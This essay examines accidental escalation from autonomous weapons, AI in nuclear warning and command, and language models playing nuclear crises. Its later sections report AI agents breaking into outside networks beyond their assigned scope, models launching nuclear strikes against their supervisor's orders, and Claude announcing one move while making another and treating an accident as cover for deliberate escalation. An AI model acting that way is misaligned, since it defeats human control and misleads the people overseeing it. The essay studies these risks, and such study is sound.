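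The model leaves out a great deal. Real forces run out of ammunition, and many do nothing below a certain threshold. No one has published measurements of r for any pair of real forces, so the argument has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

### Normal accidents

Some of that evidence comes from the study of industrial disasters. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed what he called normal accident theory, which he set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties:

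- Interactive complexity: the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see.
- Tight coupling: one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to pause or improvise.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it was shut, misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. Each problem was ordinary, but together they destroyed much of the reactor core. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come with the design of the system, however rare they are. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions.

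Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted its first policy on autonomous weapons, applied normal accident theory to these weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and *Army of None* (2018). An autonomous weapon is complex because its software meets conditions its makers never tested, including an enemy trying to deceive it. Removing the human operator tightens the coupling, because an operator who can hesitate provides slack. Scharre therefore judges a weapon partly by how much damage it could do before people regained control. A thousand copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas other gunners may not repeat a tired gunner's mistake.

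One weakness of Perrow's theory is that it predicts accidents but not how often they will happen, and almost any accident can be made to fit it afterwards. Berkeley researchers studying what they called high-reliability organisations pointed to aircraft carriers, whose flight decks are complex and tightly coupled but remarkably safe. Their crews drill constantly, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This is a good reason to doubt that accidents are inevitable in everything an army automates. It is less reassuring about the strait, because a navy cannot rehearse its first encounter with software the enemy keeps secret.

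A more serious limit of normal accident theory is that it can explain why the boats fired on each other, but not why two governments would then go to war over the incident. According to a review in War on the Rocks that discusses Scharre's work, people remain responsible for starting wars and setting their aims, and autonomous weapons will not replace the decisions of senior leaders.

### RAND's wargame

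RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, used a wargame to study how governments might behave in a conflict where forces included AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to allow. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes the game.

The players used this choice of settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that nobody had sought. RAND calls this inadvertent, although a shot that no commander chose is closer to accidental escalation. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. In the model, an enemy who starts firing less, or deliberately misses, may not lower r if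 the other side's software cannot recognise the gesture.

This evidence is thin. One game with one set of players cannot show how often escalation would occur, or whether the same players would have escalated anyway with crewed ships. A game's rules also have to specify how its machines behave, so a designer who expects fast machines to overreact can easily write that into the rules. RAND describes the report as exploratory and recommends further games.

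The flash war hypothesis could be better tested with a randomised trial that gives half the groups of players autonomous forces and the other half crewed ones in an otherwise identical crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that used this method to vary what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. Language models used as crisis advisers raise a separate problem because they influence what leaders decide, not just how their forces react.

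### When a cyber agent leaves its assigned scope

Computer networks are probably the closest thing in war to a stock exchange, since an attack on them needs no flight time and uses little ammunition. An AI cyber agent is software that pursues a goal in a network through many steps it chooses itself. Suppose an intelligence agency tells one to collect shipping records from a foreign port, and the agent also breaks into the network of the company that supplies the port's electricity. If the company's staff find foreign code in the power grid during a crisis, they cannot tell whether someone is spying, preparing a blackout or running an agent that has strayed beyond its task.

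The agency's government could explain that the intrusion was a mistake, but a government preparing a blackout would say the same. The agency's government might also prefer to keep quiet, because an explanation would reveal the operation against the port.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents undergoing cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their scope. They show little about how a government would react if it suspected a hostile state, because they involved private companies in peacetime that eventually admitted to them.

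Earlier cyberattacks are somewhat reassuring, because governments have generally treated even very costly ones as something short of war. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies across the world and did an estimated 10 billion dollars of damage. The United States took about eight months to blame Russia publicly, and responded with sanctions. But governments have had months to work out what happened, and a defence that automatically struck back at the apparent source would give up that time.

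### How rarely wars begin by accident

Political scientists who study how wars start tend to be sceptical of stories like the one about the strait. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that crises almost never escalate into wars that nobody wanted. He disputes ideas associated with the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that a state can make a threat more believable by tying its own hands, for instance by creating a real risk that events will slip out of control or by leaving the decision to a machine. Reiter replies that governments avoid doing this because the wrong war would do them far too much harm, so they prefer a less convincing threat that leaves them a way out.

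He finds almost no cases of inadvertent escalation to war since 1945, and none in which a state had deliberately created the risk to make its threats more convincing. In the chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, he concludes that no state has given a computer the power to start a war.

RAND's players gave up some control to show resolve, which is close to what Reiter says governments avoid. Perhaps they did so because nobody dies in a wargame. But a navy can also let its patrol boats operate automatically without believing that it has let a computer start a war. The flash war hypothesis concerns this smaller kind of delegation.

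Quackenbush (2023) writes that modern research traces the First World War, the usual example of an accidental war, to deliberate choices. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, observed that the theory of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of the July 1914 crisis. If that interpretation is wrong, the theory loses most of its historical support.

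Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, makes a similar case in CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024). During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and American leaders held off retaliating. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and the United States and Iran did not go to war over it. Reiter adds the 2025 fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States, in which Iran struck an American base it knew had missile defences and did not attack American warships. The United States began a much larger air campaign against Iran the following February. Washington chose to attack, so this doesn't count against Reiter's claim about accidents, but it does show that restraint in one crisis didn't secure a lasting peace.

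How rare accidental wars are depends partly on the definition. Robert Jervis counted a war as inadvertent if the states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values, a definition that includes many wars governments chose. Lindley and Schildkraut argue that miscalculation and misperception have come to dominate decisions to go to war. If they are right, an automated clash could contribute to a war without any loss of control, by convincing a government that the other side had already started one.

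The Hoover Institution's *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024) argues that incidents between American and Chinese forces would be unlikely to cause a war by themselves, but that Beijing might use one as a pretext for a war it already wanted. More reliable software would do little to prevent that.

### When the loss is a drone

Lin-Greenberg has also tested whether uncrewed aircraft make escalation more likely. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he put national security professionals through crisis scenarios that differed only in whether the aircraft involved was a drone or crewed. Groups that lost a drone escalated less than groups that lost a crewed aircraft, a pattern he calls remote-controlled restraint. Leaders can let the loss of a machine pass, but a pilot's death creates anger and pressure to retaliate. On this question, the study is better evidence than RAND's game because it varied only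 one factor, and he backed it up with a survey experiment and case studies.

Countries have sometimes held back from retaliating over the loss of a drone. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said would have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate for an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not strike back.

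If losing a drone matters little to governments, they may send drones into places where they would not risk a pilot, and their rivals may be more willing to shoot at the drones. Suppose, for illustration, that each lost drone is a fifth as likely to cause escalation as each lost crewed aircraft. If drones lead to ten times as many shootdowns, the total risk doubles. RAND suggests that crewed forces deter better, perhaps because an attacker has less to fear from destroying a machine.

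The other reason is that these aircraft had remote pilots and were shot at, whereas in a flash war the machines do the shooting. If the second navy's boat sank a ferry, its government could not expect the same restraint just because the boat had no crew.

### Weighing the evidence

A flash war requires both an automated clash that grows before anyone can stop it and leaders who then keep fighting. Perrow, Scharre and RAND's game mostly concern the first condition, while Reiter and Lin-Greenberg mostly concern the second, so their views are largely compatible. Schelling connected the two in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine. "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote, and he concluded that governments should constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

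The historical record is the stronger evidence, because it shows how governments acted when they faced real wars. But it is weaker than it looks when the possible loss is enormous. If there had been a hundred comparable crises since 1945 and no accidental war, the true risk could still be 3 percent per crisis. A risk that high would produce such a record about one time in twenty, and it would mean a 60 percent chance of at least one accidental war in the next thirty crises.

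The record also comes from crises in which people controlled the forces. Reiter himself credits aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications with making inadvertent escalation much less likely after 1945. These let leaders find out what had happened and tell their forces to stop. Where jamming has pushed armies towards autonomy, as in Ukraine, weapons may be acting on their own just where leaders are least able to see what is happening or call them back.

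An automated skirmish seems quite possible, but a major war arising from one alone seems unlikely. Such a war becomes more likely if the machines can kill hundreds of people, or destroy something a government considers essential, in the minutes before anyone understands what has happened. This favours limits on how much force a system can use without human approval. The case for keeping uncrewed boats out of the strait is weaker, because the alternative may be crewed ships, whose loss is much harder to play down.

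## AI in nuclear warning and command

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of machines that can do irreparable harm before anyone understands what has happened. An American president who learns of incoming missiles may have about ten minutes to decide whether to fire back, on evidence he cannot check himself. AI could improve or corrupt that evidence, and it could shape the advice he gets. It could also make a government fear losing the submarines it relies on to retaliate or, in the worst case, launch missiles without the president's order.

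### From satellite to launch order

The time pressure comes mainly from launch on warning, the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land, based on sensor data. Land-based missiles often sit in silos whose locations rivals know, so a president who waits may lose them. The president could also hold fire until the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that American plans contain elements of all three options, and that Washington deliberately keeps its enemies uncertain.

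The first sign of an attack would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust. Ground radars detect the missiles later, once they rise above the horizon. American procedure calls for both, because sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Duty officers discuss the data in a threat assessment conference, a secure call that follows a script. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference prepares the response with the president. He chooses among prepared strike options, which an aide carries in a briefcase known as the football, and proves his identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon then sends a short encrypted order to submarines, missile silos and bombers, where two people must verify it before they act. Only the bombers can be recalled after launch.

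According to Hays, the total warning time is 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. Governments do not publish how they would divide that time, so the minutes in the table below are a rough illustration for a 30-minute flight. The last column describes the United States.

| Stage | Minutes | Place of AI |
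|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 | Older automation in use; machine learning under study |
| Radars confirm, officers assess | 8 | Proposed for combining sensor data and screening out false alarms |
| President confers and decides | 10 | Proposed for advice; ruled out for the decision |
| Order goes out, crews launch | 5 | Proposed for rerouting messages around damaged links; ruled out for launching on its own |
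| Margin before impact | 5 | None |

If a submarine fired a missile from close enough to hit in 15 minutes, detecting it, assessing the threat and launching a response would take all of that time, so the president would have time to decide only if his staff hurried. In a real case from March 1980, described in a record published by the National Security Archive, two Soviet missiles were launched from the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one covered Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a conference to assess the launch and ended it after five minutes, when they knew that both missiles would land in Kamchatka.

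Nuclear warning has been partly automated since at least the 1970s, when American satellites used software to tell missile plumes from background heat. More recently, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered data, and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, is exploring how AI could speed up human decisions. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points.

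The boundary of the nuclear system is not obvious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, separates command authority, which the American military calls NC2, from the wider NC3 system. He describes NC2 as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from planning and monitoring to the decision itself. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority. A president who picks a strike option is exercising command authority, while the satellite that alerted him and the telephone he uses belong to NC3. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. A much larger set of ordinary military and intelligence systems, including Maven, belongs to neither NC2 nor NC3 but can supply information to both.

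The distinction matters because governments' pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use cover the decision to launch, and most of the AI will be used elsewhere. It also explains some of the disagreement over how far AI has already spread. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. Five months later, the experts quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) treated AI as already present in parts of NC3. They may have been counting older or more peripheral software. The public evidence mostly concerns experiments and plans, and there is even less of it for China and Russia.

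### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

At about 3 a.m. on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed, according to a memo to President Carter in the same archive. Alarms also sounded at other American bases, UPI (2019) reports.

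According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician caused the false alarm by mistakenly putting a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack into a NORAD computer. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. But the radar sites saw no missiles, and relations with Moscow were calm enough that officers had doubted the warning from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes elsewhere that after six minutes satellite data had not confirmed an attack either, and leaders decided against retaliation.

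In 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that three more false warnings within two weeks had come from the same component in NORAD's computer system, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). After the second, on June 3, engineers changed the software to recognise a repeat, but it did not immediately identify a similar error on June 6. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that Brown warned Carter to expect further false alerts but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. According to the memo that Time quoted, he also saw no chance that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

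On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors as a real attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

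*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation, a more careful claim than the common one that he saved the world. His superiors might have waited for ground radars, which would have shown nothing. But US-Soviet relations were far worse than in 1979, and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike.

Independent sensors and a calm political climate stopped the alarm in 1979. In 1983 Petrov had to judge the warning before any radar could have helped him, and he relied on his idea of what an attack would look like. An AI system might have done well or badly in his place. Its developers would have to train it on simulations, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. The 1979 alarm itself came from a simulation, and a model trained on similar ones might have been very confident that the attack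 was real.

An enemy could also cause a false alarm on purpose. Someone who can tamper with a model's training data or incoming signals might make it report missiles that don't exist or miss real ones. A third party might do this to start a war between its enemies. War games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe, suggest that governments would be tempted to interfere with each other's nuclear networks. Many players who were given a way to hack an opponent's NC3 used it in a crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

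### How much to believe an alarm

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, or about one attack every 27 years. If the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, about 10 of every 11 alarms will be false.

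Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

chance that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 99 ÷ 1,099

About 9 percent of alarms are therefore real. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, about 100 would remain alongside the 99 real ones, so about half of all alarms would be real.

That is a large improvement, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what leaders do with it:

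mistaken launches = false alarms × share of false alarms that leaders act on

If a warning system produced 1,000 false alarms in a million days and leaders fired on 1 percent of them, they would launch by mistake ten times. With a better system that produced only 100 false alarms, the same leaders would launch by mistake once. But if they trusted the better system so much that they fired on 12 percent of its false alarms, they would launch by mistake twelve times. A tenfold cut in false alarms therefore raises the total risk of a mistaken launch if it makes leaders more than ten times as likely to act on each one.

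If AI cut false alarms tenfold, raising the chance that an alarm is real from 9 to 50 percent, mistaken launches would increase only if leaders became more than ten times as likely to launch on an alarm. If their readiness rose only in proportion to the chance that an alarm is real, by a factor of about 5.5, mistaken launches would still fall by nearly half. But leaders may not respond proportionally. A president who would never launch on a 9 percent chance that an attack is real might do so on a 50 percent chance, and mistaken launches would then rise from zero. Automation bias would also make leaders readier to launch.

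Alarms are much more reliable when a second sensor has to confirm them. Suppose the radars are as accurate as the satellites, their errors are independent, and officers believe an attack only when both report it. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day about once in the million days, and together they would catch 98 of the 100 attacks, one fewer than the satellites alone. An alarm from both would be real about 99 percent of the time.

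This calculation works only if the errors are independent. Some proposals would use AI to merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment, which could be more accurate on average than either source. But a flaw in the merging software would affect the data from both, and officers who saw only the merged result could not make the comparison between sources that helped in 1979. The existing warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, and Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from large constellations of newer, cheaper satellites that have not.

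### Advice that narrows the choice

A president facing a missile warning already chooses from a list of options, carried in the nuclear football, that planners wrote long before the crisis. Strategic Command can adapt these options as events unfold. AI would let staff draft and compare them faster, and could model how the enemy might respond to each.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that leaders under pressure will receive machine-generated lists of options that leave out creative solutions. A system that planners built to match weapons to targets might accurately describe six well-developed strikes but omit the option of telephoning the other side. The president would still make the final decision, but only among options that someone else's software had selected. Hays suggests designing the display to show trade-offs between scenarios instead of yes-or-no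 options, so that leaders have room to consider diplomacy.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days, but Kennedy's advisers had nearly two weeks to discard them.

AI can also influence a president who never consults it. Suppose a language model summarizes a week of reports on Russian troop movements for an analyst, and the summary omits the word "exercise". The analyst's assessment goes to a regional command and from there into the intelligence briefing. By the time a warning officer sees an ambiguous signal, everyone believes war is more likely than it is. Shanahan thinks this influence is easy to overlook because the people making nuclear decisions may not know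 that AI has shaped their view. He would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

In the warning example, an alarm from the original sensors was real about 9 percent of the time. If bad advice convinces officers that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, when it is actually 1 in 10,000, they will conclude that the same alarm is about 50 percent likely to be real. Their confidence rises as much as it would if false alarms had been cut tenfold, even though the sensors have not improved.

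In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence ran a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. The results contributed to a war scare in late 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN was nothing like modern AI, but its main fault lay with the people who supplied the data, so a more capable model given the same data could have made the same mistake.

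Tests in which language models play national leaders raise different questions. Here the model has no authority, and the danger comes from people who treat its output as background information.

### Submarines that no longer seem safe

A president can risk doubting an alarm if he knows that his country could still retaliate after being hit. For most nuclear powers, this second-strike capability depends on missiles that are hard to find because they are carried by submarines or trucks. Shanahan says it would be especially destabilising if AI could continuously track these forces. Software could search satellite images for camouflaged launchers, or combine faint signals from many underwater sensors to follow a submarine.

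A country that expects to lose its hidden missiles in a first strike has a reason to use them early. Its rival knows this and has more reason to strike first, so the pressure to attack can grow even if neither country wants a war.

Finding some submarines is not enough to make such an attack attractive. Suppose a country keeps five at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker sinks all five only 59 percent of the time. In the other 41 percent, at least one survives, with enough missiles to destroy many cities. The calculation changes if the attacker relies on a single breakthrough that would work against either all the submarines or none.

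There is little evidence that AI can do this. Shanahan presents it as a possibility, and no one has publicly demonstrated reliable tracking of a whole submarine fleet. Seawater blocks light and radio, and a navy can respond with quieter boats or decoys. Mobile missiles are probably easier to find, but AI Frontiers' account of the 2026 war with Iran describes American drones spending months trying to find hidden missiles before Iranian crews could fire them. Those drones were circling over Iranian territory in a war already under way. Finding every launcher in Russia or China at once, before any of them fired, would be much harder.

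A government could, however, come to fear for its submarines on weaker evidence than a rival would need to attack them. No navy can prove that a rival lacks a secret method of tracking its submarines, and a government with few weapons can tolerate fewer losses. It might build more missiles, or prepare to launch on warning because it no longer trusts that it could retaliate after an attack. Preparing to launch on warning would make every flaw in its warning system more dangerous, even if its submarines had never been at risk.

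A conventional war could create the same fear through inadvertent escalation. Hays notes that the American military uses its nuclear-certified communications satellites mainly for ordinary traffic, so an enemy targeting system that classified satellites by their daily use might propose one of them as a conventional target.

### Machines that retaliate

The Soviet Union came closest to automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

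Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic, since it assigned launch authority by machine but left the decision to launch to a person. Its defenders could argue that it made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who knew their country would retaliate even if they died had less need to fire on an uncertain warning. It also required actual explosions, which are harder to mistake than a missile on a screen. But a single accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might have met its conditions, and the officer in the bunker would have had very few ways to check what had happened.

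Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response system based on AI. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond, so an enemy might hope to destroy the command system first.

A leader might also want to hand the launch decision to a computer to frighten other countries. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was to give up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away his steering wheel. Handing the decision to a computer might have this effect, since fear of death would not stop it from launching.

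Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In the first experiment, the 800 participants, all members of the public, then read a second version in which Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon. About half read that he kept the final decision, and the others read that he had given it to an AI system that would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action.

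Explicit threats worked better than the vague one. They raised the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not from 35 to 56 percent, and lowered support for defying Putin from 54 to 45 percent. Automation added to the effect. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying him (20 percent compared with 10.9 percent).

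The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The participants in the third study were 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent when Putin would decide and 39.1 percent when the machine would, which is not a meaningful difference. They also saw no significantly greater risk of accident with the machine. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine that no one can bargain with, or may have thought that voters would forgive them more readily for backing down.

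These results justify only modest concern. Nine points in a sample of 117 is a net shift of about ten people. If the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, Schelling's steering wheel cannot be the whole explanation. The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find this hard to establish, and a leader could announce an automatic system while secretly keeping a way to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken the threat, and they do not recommend that any state build one. Evidence about what leaders have actually done points in the opposite direction, since Reiter finds that governments avoid giving up control in this way. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret instead of using it to frighten anyone, so its purpose was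 presumably to ensure retaliation.

### The case that leaders will keep control

A guest commentator in AI Frontiers thinks worries about AI launching nuclear weapons are a distraction. Political leaders are very confident in their own judgment, and few would let software choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on nuclear war. Autocrats are even less likely to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch, and the country's military modernisation aims to give Beijing more control over operations. On this view, leaders can easily promise to keep humans in charge because they never planned to do otherwise.

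The commentator adds that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear strikes. AI helps them repeatedly find a moving target among thousands, hit it and check the result, but nuclear forces mostly aim at large targets that planners chose in advance. Besides the lack of training data, no one knows how to make a model fully resistant to an enemy's tricks. The article quotes a study that describes decades of "automation but not autonomy" in nuclear command. A computer can filter radar signals or route an order without deciding whether the order is given. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI in nuclear decisions.

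Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that better software could more quickly recognise a false alarm caused by a training tape or reflected sunlight, and could detect a real attack earlier. Hays writes that clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more decision-makers. In the earlier table's example, cutting assessment from eight minutes to four would give the president fourteen minutes instead of ten. On this argument, refusing to use AI is also risky, because older systems have repeatedly raised false alarms.

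Much of this argument is convincing as a reply to the fear that a government will casually give a chatbot control of its missiles, and most of the available evidence supports it. The figure from the Chinese procurement study is weaker evidence than it appears, since a state would be unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects in published requests. Leaders have also delegated more authority than the argument implies. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and Perimeter did something similar in the Soviet Union. In both countries the authority passed to people, but leaders delegated it because they feared that an attack would kill them or cut them off before they could respond. The same fear could make an automated system attractive.

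The reply only partly succeeds on false warning. AI would reduce the danger if officers kept separate sources to compare, leaders did not become much quicker to fire, and the time saved reached the president. A military that saves four minutes on assessment may instead use the time to act sooner. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness itself can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy, whereas the Pentagon's AI strategy treats speed as an advantage.

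The AI Frontiers article argues that governments should focus on regulating hypersonic glide weapons rather than worry about AI launching missiles. These weapons manoeuvre on their way to the target and can avoid radar for longer, which the article says could reduce the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. Satellites should still detect the heat of their launch, so a president would mostly lose the radar confirmation, which is a serious loss in a system that depends on both kinds of sensor.

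The commentator's confidence in leaders does little to address the problem of narrow advice, because a president who distrusts AI completely may still rely on a general whose briefing drew on it. The commentator recognises that AI can mislead people and recommends educating political and military leaders about it. Such education would help a president ask better questions, but they would also need to know which parts of the briefing came from a model, as Shanahan proposes.

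A leader's wish to keep control does not protect his submarines. Better warning might even lead a worried government to rely on launching early, because it would trust the warning more than its forces' ability to survive. A government that believes its submarines are safe can treat an alarm as probably false and wait for radar confirmation, but one that has lost this confidence is under pressure to fire sooner or to give someone else the authority to do so. The pressure is greatest in a crisis, when a false alarm is easiest to believe.

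## How language models behave in simulated crises

Even if leaders never let software launch a missile, they may choose from options that a language model helped to draft. Since 2024, researchers have used simulated crises to study what such models would recommend. In some experiments, models play rival governments over many turns, while in others a model answers a single question about what one government should do.

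Two studies from 2026 reached very different results, mostly because the researchers designed their tests differently and counted different things. In the first, models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. In the second, models recommended using them in fewer than 2 percent of their answers about escalation.

### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that started this line of research. Eight imaginary nations, all run by the same language model, shared a world for 14 simulated days. Each nation had a history and goals loosely based on a real power, and some wanted to overturn the existing order while others wanted to keep it. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear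 attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences before the next day began. The prompts stated that the models' actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, by having each play the nations in a war game. All five escalated in some form, and most did so even in a scenario that began without conflict. The nations tended to enter arms races. Sudden jumps in violence were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results, and that readers should not treat them as a forecast of how such models would act in general.

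That experiment had no human players to compare the models with. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game offered no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues also cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed models' decisions.

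Newer models have since replaced all of the ones Rivera's team tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment on 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1, stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour, and models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

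Kenneth Payne at King's College London ran the most detailed contest so far. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two imaginary nuclear superpowers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model first assessed the crisis and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received a description of each action but not the number that the program used to score it.

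Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and the models did not always try to correct them. In one passage, Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the opponent would see both as parts of a plan. A side that escalates by accident can therefore go on to escalate deliberately if it finds the accident useful.

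On the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. When it chose a middle rung, from a nuclear demonstration to a first tactical strike, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level. Each model appears 14 times, since a game against itself counts twice, so one appearance accounts for about seven percentage points.

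| Model | Tactical nuclear threshold or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (chosen) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (both accidents) |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because the program's accident rule escalated its choices. In one game it had chosen to give a final warning before a strategic strike, without firing anything, and in the other it had chosen a campaign of several tactical strikes.

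### What the 95 percent figure counts

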